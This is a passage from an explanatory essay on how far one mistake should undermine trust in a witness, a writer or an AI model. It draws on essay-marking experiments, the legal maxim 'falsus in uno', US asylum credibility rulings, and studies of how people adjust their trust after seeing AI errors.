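Jansen and colleagues' markers were all trainees, and experienced teachers might be better at judging each criterion separately. In a separate experiment by Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), *Judgment accuracy in experienced versus student teachers*, 36 experienced teachers and 47 student teachers assessed four essays. The experienced teachers were harsher than the student teachers, and both groups were harsher than expert raters and a computer scoring system.

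Möller, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Judgment accuracy of German student texts*, found a similar pattern when 91 experienced teachers and 136 student teachers each assessed ten reports by ninth graders. The experienced teachers were stricter and disagreed with each other more. Subject knowledge helped more than experience, since teachers who had specialised in German ranked the reports more like the experts did.

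A teacher who takes two points off every essay can still keep spelling separate from argument, so strictness isn't the same as a halo effect. But the results fit the idea that experts overestimate how damning an error is. Jansen and colleagues discuss their teachers' harshness in terms of an "expert blind spot", where people who know a subject well forget how hard it is for learners. An expert with this blind spot would underestimate how often competent people make a given slip, and so hold it against them too much.

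A larger experiment, *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the size of the problem. It covered 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee English teachers. Language quality and content each affected judgments of other qualities, but both effects were much smaller than the trainees' ability to tell better texts from worse ones. Trainees were more accurate when they took more time and went back and forth between essays. Those who reported more marking experience tended to be slightly less accurate.

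Markers may rely on spelling partly because they judge it better than other qualities of writing. *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment* (Trüb, Möller and colleagues, 2025) found that 200 trainees assessing sixth graders' texts agreed with experts more closely about spelling and punctuation than about coherence or detail. Rubrics may do less to correct this reliance on spelling in experienced markers. *The impact of rater experience and essay quality on raters' decision-making behaviors* (Sahan, 2019) suggests that, as markers gain experience, they may come to rely more on their own judgment and less on the scoring criteria.

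### Scientists and students as judges of arguments

Essay markers know a lot about writing but may not be experts on the essay's topic. *Judging the plausibility of arguments in scientific texts* (von der Muehlen, Richter and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 postdocs and advanced doctoral students working in psychology. Both groups read two texts about smoking, each with 22 statements, and judged whether each statement was plausible. Five statements in each text contained faulty reasoning. One claimed that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it, which is circular.

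von der Muehlen's dissertation, which includes the experiment, gives the detailed results. Scientists spotted 76% of the weak arguments and students 58%. Scientists wrongly rejected 15% of the strong arguments and students 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. By these figures, a scientist was about five times as likely to reject a weak argument as a strong one, and a student about three times as likely. So a scientist's objection is better evidence of a real fault.

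Participants also thought aloud as they judged one of the texts. Scientists considered whether the reason supported the claim in 47% of their judgments, and students did so in 12%. Students relied on intuition in 44% of their judgments, and scientists in 27%. Participants were right 90% of the time when they checked the link between reason and claim, and 75% of the time when they didn't. Scientists took 34 seconds per statement, compared with 24 for students.

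Checking the link between reason and claim explained only part of the scientists' advantage. They were also reading about their own field, where knowledge may have helped them see why a reason was inadequate, and nobody has shown that they would do as well with a text outside it, such as one about concrete. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support a British Psychological Society summary, which attributes the advantage to an ability to forget what they know and judge an argument on its merits.

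The experiment also included no slips. Every weak argument had a fault in its reasoning, so the results show that scientists are better at finding material errors, but not whether they are better at ignoring immaterial ones. The two abilities are probably related, because checking whether a reason still supports the claim despite an error is close to checking whether the error is a slip. But a scientist could be excellent at this and still think less of an author who misdates a famous study.

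### From marking essays to judging truth

In one respect, marking is a better test of overreaction than a mock trial, because a marker has the whole essay and can judge how well the writer supports each argument without having to trust the writer. Spelling should therefore have almost no effect on the mark for argument, except where it makes a sentence hard to follow, and any larger effect is a mistake. The port official has to take some of the argument on trust, so she can't learn from the marking experiments how much confidence to lose after a slip.

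They are also a poor guide to how strongly she is likely to react. The essays that lost 0.2 points for their arguments had about 27 more errors than the others, while Model A got one date wrong. And a teacher judges how well a pupil argued, not whether the pupil is right, and a well-argued essay can still reach a false conclusion.

Some of the halo effect may come from a habit that works in ordinary classrooms. Rezaei and Lovorn point out that good writers usually know the subject better, and that their experiment deliberately reversed this. A teacher in a hurry who treats spelling as a clue to knowledge may often be right about native speakers but wrong about pupils writing in a second language. Rezaei and Lovorn cite the language-testing researcher Hamp-Lyons, who similarly argues that markers used to typical native writing may overreact to a poorer paper because they can't judge how much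 worse it is.

This is the chemist's mistake with the unit of chloride. Knowing the subject protects a judge from missing a material flaw, and should protect against treating a common error as rare. It helps less when the arguer comes from a group whose errors the expert doesn't know. Researchers could test this directly by giving chemists and laypeople the same argument about corrosion, with and without a wrong date, and asking them how likely the conclusion is to be true. The marking and argument experiments here didn't measure that judgment.

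## What rules have courts made about witnesses who get one thing wrong?

Courts need rules about witnesses' mistakes because a trial judge has to tell jurors what they may do with them. The strictest instruction comes from a Latin maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Taken literally, it means jurors must ignore all of a witness's testimony if one statement is false. Nineteenth-century American courts argued over whether jurors had to do this or simply could, and over which false statements should count.

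### From a command to a permission

Early English law sometimes came close to the strict rule. In the case of Titus Oates, a notorious seventeenth-century perjurer, the court rejected the evidence of a witness who admitted lying under oath at the defendant's suggestion. George Fisher explains in *The jury's rise as lie detector* that courts of that period relied on the oath's supposed divine power to make people tell the truth, and presumed that sworn evidence was true. A witness who had already sworn falsely had shown that the oath didn't work on them, which removed the main reason to believe anything else they swore.

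Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, rejected this reasoning in *King v. Teal* (1809). A jury had convicted Teal and another defendant of conspiring to name the wrong man as the father of Hannah Stringer's child. Stringer testified that Teal was the real father and had persuaded her to swear otherwise. Teal's lawyer argued that a confessed perjurer couldn't be a witness. Ellenborough replied that a person who has sworn falsely about one fact may still feel bound by a later oath. He said the lie could be a good reason for jurors to disbelieve everything she said, but that was for them to decide, and the judge could not exclude her testimony.

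Pearson relied on this ruling in *State v. Williams* (1855), when the Supreme Court of North Carolina reconsidered the maxim. He found no English case that made the maxim binding on juries. He suggested that American lawyers had borrowed it from the church, admiralty and equity courts, where professional judges decided the facts.

The witness in *Williams* had admitted holding things back from the grand jury to protect the defendant, and the defendant wanted the trial jury to ignore the witness completely. Pearson saw that the strict rule could be self-defeating in such a case. If jurors conclude that a witness lied earlier because they believe what he is saying now, the rule makes them disregard testimony they have just decided is true. It would also make them stop and try the witness for perjury. If eleven jurors thought he had lied and one didn't, the rule would not apply, because they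 would not have convicted him.

Judge Battle agreed that the conviction should stand but wanted to keep the strict rule for lies told during the trial. He argued that when a defendant's life is at stake, jurors should not try to separate the sound parts of a corrupt witness's testimony from the rest. That worry is reasonable for prosecution witnesses, but Battle would have applied the rule to defence witnesses too, and a jury that had to ignore a defendant's only witness could hang an innocent person.

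Other courts also refused to make the maxim mandatory. In *Commonwealth v. Billings* (1867), the Massachusetts court declined to adopt it as a rule of evidence, even for witnesses who had deliberately lied about something material.

### Wilful and material falsehoods

Courts that kept the maxim limited it. In *State v. Henderson* (1898), a Minnesota jury had found that Henry Henderson was the father of a child. The trial judge had told jurors that they could reject all of a witness's testimony if they had reason to believe that the witness had "testified falsely". The Minnesota Supreme Court thought there was ample evidence for the verdict, but it ordered a new trial because this instruction was too broad.

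Under Start's opinion, the maxim applies only if the witness made the false statement knowingly and wilfully and the statement concerns a material fact in the case. Even then, jurors may believe the rest of the testimony, and they may not use the maxim to reject anything that other credible evidence confirms. A mistake about the weekday meets neither condition if the day has no bearing on the case.

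The wilfulness condition is easy to justify with Bayes' rule. Suppose a juror is 90% sure that a witness is generally honest. If 1% of honest witnesses and 20% of dishonest ones would tell a deliberate lie about a material fact, such a lie should lower the juror's confidence to 31%. A mistake is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because honest witnesses also misremember things. If 20% of honest witnesses and 25% of dishonest ones would make a given mistake, it should lower the juror's confidence only to 88%.

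Materiality matters partly because it helps show whether the witness lied. People rarely lie about things that make no difference, so a false statement about the weather is more likely to be a mistake than a false statement about who held the knife. The exception for confirmed testimony also makes sense, because if a photograph shows the defendant at the scene, jurors no longer need to trust the witness who said he was there. In the same way, the port official doesn't need to trust Model A about a sum she has done herself.

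The weak point is that jurors must decide whether a false statement was a lie. The Illinois Supreme Court advised in 1871 that they should be charitable about mistakes and could reject the testimony of wilful liars. That is sound advice if jurors can tell the two apart, but Fisher finds little evidence that ordinary people separate truth from lies much better than chance. Lavis and Brewer's experiments also suggest that one proven error can make a witness seem dishonest. In the example above, a juror who can't tell a lie from a mistake should allow for both. Honest witnesses make a false statement of either kind 21% of the time and dishonest ones 45%, so the juror's confidence in the witness should fall to 81%. A juror who wrongly feels sure that the statement was a lie will lower it to 31%.

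In Canada, jurors and judges may accept all, some or none of what a witness says, according to Criminal Law Notebook's *Analyzing Testimony*. The law also distinguishes a witness's credibility, meaning honesty, from reliability, meaning accuracy, so a witness can be credible but unreliable. *Analyzing Testimony* adds that a witness who isn't credible cannot give reliable evidence. That goes too far, since a liar with a good memory may be accurate about anything they have no reason to lie about.

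### Errors that the other side may not prove

Another common-law rule keeps some errors away from jurors. A matter is collateral if it bears on the case only through the witness's credibility. A lawyer may usually ask a witness about a collateral matter but must accept the answer, and can't call another witness or produce a document just to contradict it. In the crane trial, a lawyer could ask the engineer whether the inspection took place on a Tuesday. If the engineer insisted it did, and the day had nothing to do with the collapse, the lawyer could not call the site manager to say it was a Wednesday.

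The rule saves time. Without it, the engineer's side would want to question the manager's diary and perhaps call someone else to defend the original date. The rule also prevents confusion, since jurors who spend an afternoon hearing about weekdays may assume that the weekday matters. Pearson made a similar objection to the strict maxim, that it would create "a trial within a trial". Finally, the rule protects witnesses from unfair surprise. The engineer came prepared to talk about the crane and can't be expected to bring proof of every incidental remark.

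Little is lost by applying the rule to an ordinary slip. The wrong weekday lowered the juror's confidence in the engineer's conclusion by only five points, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon on it. The rule also gives less reason to search everything a witness has ever said, which would turn up a mistake by almost anyone.

But an error's value as evidence depends on how often reliable witnesses make it. Because the rule depends instead on what the error is about, applying it rigidly could exclude a collateral error that almost no reliable witness would make. Courts generally make an exception for evidence of bias. If the engineer denies having taken money from the crane's manufacturer, the other side can prove that the engineer was paid, because the payment gives jurors a reason to doubt everything the engineer says in the manufacturer's favour.

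### Small inconsistencies in asylum claims

Rules about witnesses' errors are especially important in US asylum cases, because applicants often have little evidence except their own account. They must show that they have suffered persecution or have good reason to fear it. An immigration judge hears the case without a jury and has to give reasons for disbelieving an applicant, so appeal courts can see which errors led to that decision.

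The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets immigration judges consider any inconsistency or inaccuracy, whether or not it goes to "the heart of the applicant's claim", but they must do so in light of "the totality of the circumstances". This is a reasonable rule about evidence, because a peripheral mistake can tell a judge something about the applicant, and the Act doesn't require judges to give it much weight. One federal appeals court nevertheless read the Act as reviving the old maxim.

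Posner (2007), in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, doubted that reading and called the maxim discredited. Henry Kadia said that police in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. The immigration judge disbelieved him, partly because his written statement dated one arrest to 28 January 2000, while he testified more than four years later that it took place on 8 January. Posner criticised the judge for failing to separate material lies from "innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies, and harmless exaggerations".

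The immigration judge had also suspected Kadia of forging a supporting affidavit, because both it and his own statement spelled "diehard" as "die heart". This would be strong evidence if the spelling were rare. Suppose only one in 100 other people would have spelled it that way. The match would then be about 100 times as likely if Kadia wrote both documents as if someone else wrote the affidavit. But Posner found that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon, where a newspaper had recently used it. If half of the people who might have written the affidavit would use that spelling, the match is only about twice as likely if Kadia forged it. Like the chemist who judges an outsider by the habits of colleagues, the immigration judge had compared Kadia with the wrong group.

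In another exchange, the judge asked Kadia whether his captors had punched or kicked him, moved on, and later held it against him that he hadn't mentioned burning rubber. An omission means little when the witness had no chance to supply the missing detail. Posner's court ordered a new hearing but did not find Kadia truthful, since other anomalies in his evidence might have justified disbelief. Posner's comments on the REAL ID Act were not binding, because Kadia had applied before it took effect.

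The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took longer to abandon its own rule that it had to uphold an immigration judge's decision to disbelieve an applicant if at least one of the judge's reasons was valid. *Alam v. Garland* (Thomas, 2021) describes the case of Morshed Alam, an applicant from Bangladesh. The immigration judge gave seven reasons for disbelieving Alam and said that he would otherwise have received asylum. On appeal, the government defended only two of those reasons, and a three-judge panel upheld the decision by two votes to one, relying on a single reason.

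In *Alam*, a larger panel of the court then overruled the single-reason rule. Suppose each of seven independent reasons halves the odds that an applicant is truthful. An immigration judge who starts at 80% should end at 3% with all seven reasons, but at 67% with only one. Under the old rule, a finding based on all seven could stand on just one, even if that one alone might not have persuaded the immigration judge. The court must now consider everything together, and no fixed number of inconsistencies decides whether an applicant is credible.

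### Lies about something else

*Alam* did not end the maxim's use against applicants who lie. In an earlier case, *Li v. Holder*, the same court had applied it to a woman who said that China had persecuted her for her religion and forced her to have an abortion. Her testimony was inconsistent only about the religious persecution, but Bea (2013) allowed the immigration judge to disbelieve both claims. One of the three appeal judges dissented.

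*Ani v. Bondi* (Bress, 2025) holds that this use of the maxim survived both the REAL ID Act and *Alam*. Daniel Ani said that Nigerian police had detained and abused him for supporting a separatist movement. The immigration judge found much of his testimony believable, and a newspaper article confirmed that he had escaped the police in 2004. But Ani had signed a statement admitting that he had paid an American woman $6,000 towards a sham marriage. He later told the judge that the marriage was real and that an official had forced him to sign. The judge disbelieved him about Nigeria as well, and the Ninth Circuit let the decision stand.

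Bress's opinion distinguishes careless mistakes from such lies. A typing error can't by itself justify disbelief, and a careless mistake about a peripheral detail doesn't suggest that the applicant is lying about what matters. The opinion also discusses an earlier applicant who lied about whether she was living with her husband because she thought the answer was crucial. The court counted the lie against her even though the answer turned out to be irrelevant. That is the right way to think about materiality when judging honesty, because what people will lie about depends on what they think they can gain, even if they are wrong.

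It's harder to say how much Ani's sham marriage should count, because people who really fear persecution also have a strong reason to cheat in order to stay. If 10% of genuine refugees and 30% of other applicants would pay for a sham marriage, a judge who was 80% confident that Ani was a genuine refugee should be 57% confident after learning of the fraud. RAICES, a Texas legal aid group, notes in *Truth-Telling Alone Does Not Equal Credibility* that the law still doesn't fault people for lying to escape persecution and reach the United States. But Ani was already there and could have applied for asylum. He chose the marriage first, which makes the fraud somewhat stronger evidence against his claim.

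The Ninth Circuit didn't have to settle on a figure, because it could overturn the finding only if the evidence would have compelled any reasonable judge to believe Ani. A ruling that an immigration judge was allowed to disbelieve someone is therefore only weak evidence that disbelief was the best conclusion.

Later rulings have kept both judges' latitude to disbelieve witnesses and the limits on it. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a decision to disbelieve an applicant who had been inconsistent about many things, from language skills to who the attackers were. In May it upheld disbelief of a man who had hidden two earlier asylum applications made under false names. But in July it faulted an immigration judge for relying on inconsistencies that the applicant had never had a chance to explain. An explanation can change how much an error counts against a witness, as it did for the one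 who confused identical twins.

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, can also fault a judge for overlooking inconsistencies. In an April ruling reported in *Immigration Board Says Judge Glossed Over Inconsistencies* (Lotshaw, 2026), it criticised a judge for finding a Cameroonian man credible without first addressing the inconsistencies in his case.

### What refugees remember

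Officials commonly look for contradictions between an asylum seeker's accounts. *Untested assumptions* (2015), a review of psychological research on asylum decisions, reports that this was the most common rule of thumb in a study of members of the Swedish Migration Board. The rule works only if people who are telling the truth give consistent accounts.

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested this in *Should discrepant accounts given by asylum seekers be taken as proof of deceit?* (*BMJ*, 2002). They interviewed Bosnian and Kosovan refugees who had come to Britain through a United Nations programme. These refugees hadn't needed to apply for asylum individually, so they had no motive to invent anything. The paper gives results for 39 of them, who answered questions on two occasions about a traumatic event and an ordinary one.

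All 39 refugees changed some of their answers. If every genuine refugee does this, the mere existence of a discrepancy can't be evidence of lying, because liars can't be more likely to change an answer. Only the number or kind of discrepancies could help an official judge whether someone is lying.

The refugees changed peripheral details more often than central events, especially when they described the traumatic experience. Those with more severe post-traumatic stress were more inconsistent when more time had passed between the interviews. Asylum seekers may wait years for a hearing, so a judge who counts small discrepancies could disbelieve the most traumatised people most often.

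The researchers had no independent record of what had happened, so they couldn't tell which answers were right. They also didn't interview people with invented stories. If liars changed their answers three times as often as genuine refugees, a large number of changes would be useful evidence of lying. But someone would have to measure that difference, because an immigration judge relying on common sense can only guess at it.

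### Can a judge's directions help?

The instruction in *Henderson* specifies which false statements may count but doesn't help jurors recognise one. A trial judge could also explain how memory goes wrong. Helm (2021) tested this in *Evaluating witness testimony* with 411 British adults, who each read a short murder case based on a real wrongful conviction.

In the strong version of the case, two witnesses independently linked the defendant to the killing straight away. In the weak version, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version thought he should be acquitted.

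Before the evidence, some participants read a basic direction warning that honest and convincing witnesses can be mistaken. Others read a fuller direction that described research on false memories and explained how they form. A third group received no direction.

| Participants who voted guilty | No direction | Fuller direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Strong evidence | 72.1% | 73.3% |

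The fuller direction lowered convictions where the witnesses' memories were suspect and left convictions almost unchanged where they weren't. It also taught some people that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they know from another setting, with 71% agreeing after the fuller direction, compared with 49% without a direction. The basic direction had no significant effect on verdicts or on agreement with any of the three statements about memory, although it slightly lowered ratings of how likely it was that the defendant was responsible.

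This is promising but not conclusive. A direct test of whether the fuller direction worked differently on weak and strong evidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Participants also read summaries alone, rather than watching a live trial or discussing the case with other jurors.

More importantly, the direction Helm tested gave people reasons to doubt a witness. Jurors who overreact to a minor error, such as a wrong weekday, need reasons to doubt the witness less, and Helm didn't test a direction that offered them. Going by Helm's result, telling jurors that honest witnesses can be inconsistent may do little, but explaining how often they misremember peripheral details, and why, might help. Helm suggests developing directions about inconsistency for cases involving trauma.

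### Does the strict rule deter lying?

The best argument for the strict rule is that it makes lying riskier. Suppose a witness's side has a 60% chance of winning, and an undiscovered lie would raise this to 70%. The lie has a 25% chance of being discovered. If jurors ignored only the lie, discovery would return the side's chance to 60%, so lying would raise its overall chance to 67.5%. If jurors ignored the witness's whole testimony, and this cut the side's chance to 20%, lying would lower its overall chance to 57.5%.

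Jurors who simply follow the evidence may not deter lying. They should trust a proven liar less, but if that lowered the liar's chance of winning only to 40%, lying would still be worthwhile, with an overall chance of 62.5%. A court might therefore accept some mistaken verdicts in return for more honest witnesses. This argument is strongest when the witness has a personal stake in the outcome, as asylum seekers do. It is weaker for an ordinary witness, because the penalty falls on whoever needed the testimony. Prosecuting the witness for perjury avoids making jurors ignore evidence they believe.

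None of this justifies punishing honest slips. People don't choose to misremember a weekday, so the threat of disbelief can't deter them from doing it. The threat might make witnesses check their facts more carefully, but the easiest way to avoid mistakes is to say less. If any error could destroy their credibility, honest witnesses would have good reason to leave out details that might have helped the jury. Rules that punish any false claim in an AI debate give the debaters the same reason to leave out useful details.

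The strict rule can also discourage people from correcting a lie. Hannah Stringer and the witness in *Williams* both admitted their own earlier dishonesty in court. If doing so had meant that nobody could act on their new testimony, they would have had less reason to come forward, and Teal might have escaped conviction.

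## What does one mistake by an AI system say about its other answers?

Jurors have met many people and can guess which mistakes a competent engineer would never make. This is harder for the port official to judge with Model A, because an AI model can solve problems that defeat experts and then fail at something most people find easy. How much she can infer from one mistake about the model's other answers depends on how strongly its abilities are correlated.

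### How closely do AI models' abilities go together?

Researchers measure AI models' abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model that is worse than others at maths is therefore usually worse at coding too. (Epoch's notes on its method give 15 benchmarks instead of 17 and swap the last two medians. Both look like slips.)

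*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Scores on every pair of eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On five of the main benchmarks, a single general score accounted for 90% of the variance between models, compared with typically 40% to 60% in human intelligence tests.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Other estimates of how much such a factor explains are lower than Krakauer's. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which the factor explained 66% of the variance, and another that found three separate abilities that were only moderately correlated. In Epoch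 AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains about half.

These numbers depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated among children of all ages, but six-year-olds with small feet don't have small vocabularies for their age. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any benchmark, so including both makes all abilities look closely related. Epoch and Krakauer both warn about this.

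Krakauer also looked at models from shorter periods, using four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the general score explained 92% of the variance. Among four released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, the general score explained 64%. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the earlier group to 0.43 in the later one. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, since one unusual model could produce the whole drop.

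The reason the scores are correlated also matters. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs performance on everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. A mistake in maths is a reason to doubt a model's chemistry if the deep explanation is right. Under the contingent one, someone who already knows who built the model and when would learn little about its chemistry from that mistake.

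Epoch found weak evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, smaller pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better at carrying out tasks on a computer than their general level predicted, and worse at vision and possibly maths. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the advantage in software has lasted through most generations, while the gap in maths may be closing. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths.

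### Why do capable models fail at easy tasks?

Strong general ability doesn't rule out strange failures, because a correlation shows only whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on puzzles written in words, and 20%, 30% and 40% on the same puzzles drawn as pictures. The scores are perfectly correlated because all three models share the same weakness, yet even the best model fails most of the picture puzzles.

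Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. When they could see a record of their moves, they scored about 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

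Pictures and text also had opposite effects on models and people in a pattern-completion test. The models did better with text, while people averaged about 44% on the text version, compared with 81% on a picture version in earlier research. The text figure comes from only nine people per format, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

An engineer who couldn't keep track of eight boxes in plain view would be too impaired to give evidence, but an AI model might fail at the same task and still analyse a corrosion study well. A judge who treats the two failures alike is, like the chemist, judging an outsider by the standards of colleagues.

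Some of a model's errors are better evidence than others about the rest of its work. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor across benchmarks, but tests with similar content, such as maths questions on different benchmarks, had more in common than that factor could explain. Models that did better than expected on a test of everyday common sense tended to do worse than expected on one that checks whether they repeat popular misconceptions. A wrong sum is therefore a better reason to recheck a model's other sums than to doubt its facts.

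### Comparing models and predicting the next answer

A correlation between benchmarks helps someone choose between models. But the official has one model and wants to know whether its other claims are right, so she also needs to know how much models differ.

Suppose models get an average of 90% of dates and 90% of chemistry questions right. If Model A could be any model released since 2019, its accuracy in each subject might typically differ from the average by ten percentage points. One wrong date should then lower her estimate of its accuracy on dates to 80%. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.8, her estimate for chemistry should fall to 82%, by the same reasoning as for the engineer's spelling and stress calculations.

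But she probably knows that Model A is one of this year's leading models. If those models differ from their average by only two points, a wrong date should lower her estimate for dates to 89.6%. With a correlation of 0.43, her estimate for chemistry falls to 89.8%. She learns almost nothing from the mistake about which kind of model she has, because the leading models are so similar.

A judge may still learn a lot about this particular answer from the mistake. The same model can perform very differently from one run to the next on the same task. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on the easier picture version of the box test, and its scores averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. Each run can involve dozens of guesses, so if mistakes were scattered at random, they would mostly even out and the three scores would be similar. Three runs are not many, but the spread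 suggests that mistakes bunch together in bad runs.

Suppose Model A misreads its source in 10% of its answers. It gets half of its claims wrong in those answers and 2% wrong in the rest. Before finding any mistake, the official should be 93% confident in a typical claim. After finding one, she should think there is a 74% chance that the model misread its source in that answer, and her confidence in another claim from the same answer should fall to 63%. If she starts a new conversation and asks about something else, her confidence should go back to 93%.

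A model will repeat some mistakes in new conversations, such as a falsehood it learned in training. She can check for this by asking for the date in several new conversations. If Model A gives 2019 every time, it has probably learned the wrong date, perhaps from a reprint. If it gives a different year each time, it is guessing, and she has more reason to doubt its account of what the study found.

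### How people generalise from an AI's answers

People seem to assume that an AI's abilities are closely linked. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated how many another person or an AI system had got right. Two thirds of them then saw the true score.

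The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of real people, so its strengths and weaknesses were about as uneven as a person's. Even with feedback, participants treated the AI's abilities as much more closely correlated than they were. When a weak AI did worse overall than expected, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low.

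This expectation has some basis, since benchmark scores suggest that AI models' abilities are more strongly correlated than people's. But the AI in the experiment was a composite, because the researchers chose language models separately for each topic to get the match they wanted. Participants may have been roughly right about AI systems in general but too slow to notice that this one was different.

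People give some weight to whether two questions are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how an unnamed model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their estimate of its chances of answering another correctly. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate.

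Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on many pairs likely to change people's minds, but the difference between the figures matches a pattern in the responses. For instance, the model predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would be unlikely to change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong one would be more likely to.

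A reasonable judge would also react more to the wrong answer, because almost any model should get the colour question right. But people can infer too much from right answers. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions the players in a football team had swapped, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that it would solve the second. When Vafa and colleagues assumed that mistakes were very harmful, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models they compared, did slightly worse than the others, because its right answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

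### Errors on tasks that people find easy

An engineer who says the newton is a unit of mass loses more credibility than one who gets the day of the week wrong, because competent engineers almost never make the first mistake. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason the same way about AI.

ChatGPT 3.5 answered 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Participants estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, learned how it had done on a different problem, and then estimated again.

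Among the 425 participants who saw ChatGPT fail, estimates fell more if people generally found the failed problem easy. The drop was about five percentage points larger for the easiest problems than for the hardest. When participants judged a person instead, the difference was about 11 points. So people applied human standards of difficulty to the AI, but difficulty affected their estimates only about half as much.

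Dreyfuss and Raux consider this a mistake, since how hard people find a problem didn't predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. But that shows only where one model fails. Failing an easy problem is evidence of low ability if weaker models fail easy problems more often than stronger ones do. If a weak model failed 20% of easy problems and a strong one 1%, an easy failure would be strong evidence that the model was weak, even if the weak model also failed 20% of hard problems. Participants knew they were judging ChatGPT but not how able it was, so their reaction could have been sensible even though it made their predictions worse.

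Another of their experiments shows how this reasoning can lead to worse choices. Participants made 60 choices about whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. On easy problems, people were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On hard ones, people were right 23% of the time and the AI still 66%. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

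The strongest reactions came from 905 current and expecting parents, who saw real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux chose pairs of answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, but in each pair one mistake was more understandable than the other. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. The less understandable mistakes reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

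The harm a mistake could do also affects how people rate an AI, even when that harm isn't evidence of the AI's ability. In Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, participants rated a simulated system that marked people near railway tracks. They considered how visible a missed person was, but their ratings depended most on where people were relative to the tracks, even though the instructions had explained that the system couldn't assess danger. Missing someone on the tracks has worse consequences than missing someone on the platform, but it isn't better evidence that the system is bad at spotting people. A judge could likewise think less of an arguer's competence just because an error turned out to be material.

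### An experiment with easy and hard errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same reaction to easy failures when people could pay to use the AI. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 577 US adults. Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

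Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy under this system is to bid what the chance is worth, so someone who cares only about average winnings and expects to succeed 70% of the time should bid $0.35.

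| Errors in ten demonstrations | Bid if the tool kept the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| One | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors lowered the bids, as Anthis and colleagues predicted. But bids fell by only six cents between one error and five, when the success rate alone would justify a fall of 20 cents. A small fall is reasonable if participants already had a firm opinion of AI tools. In the Beta model, a six-cent fall corresponds to a judge whose prior opinion has the weight of about 23 earlier demonstrations. Participants may also have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, which would explain why even those who had seen nine successes bid so little.

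Participants' bids depended little on whether the tool got easy or hard diagrams wrong. They bid an average of $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The gap didn't grow when the tool made several errors.

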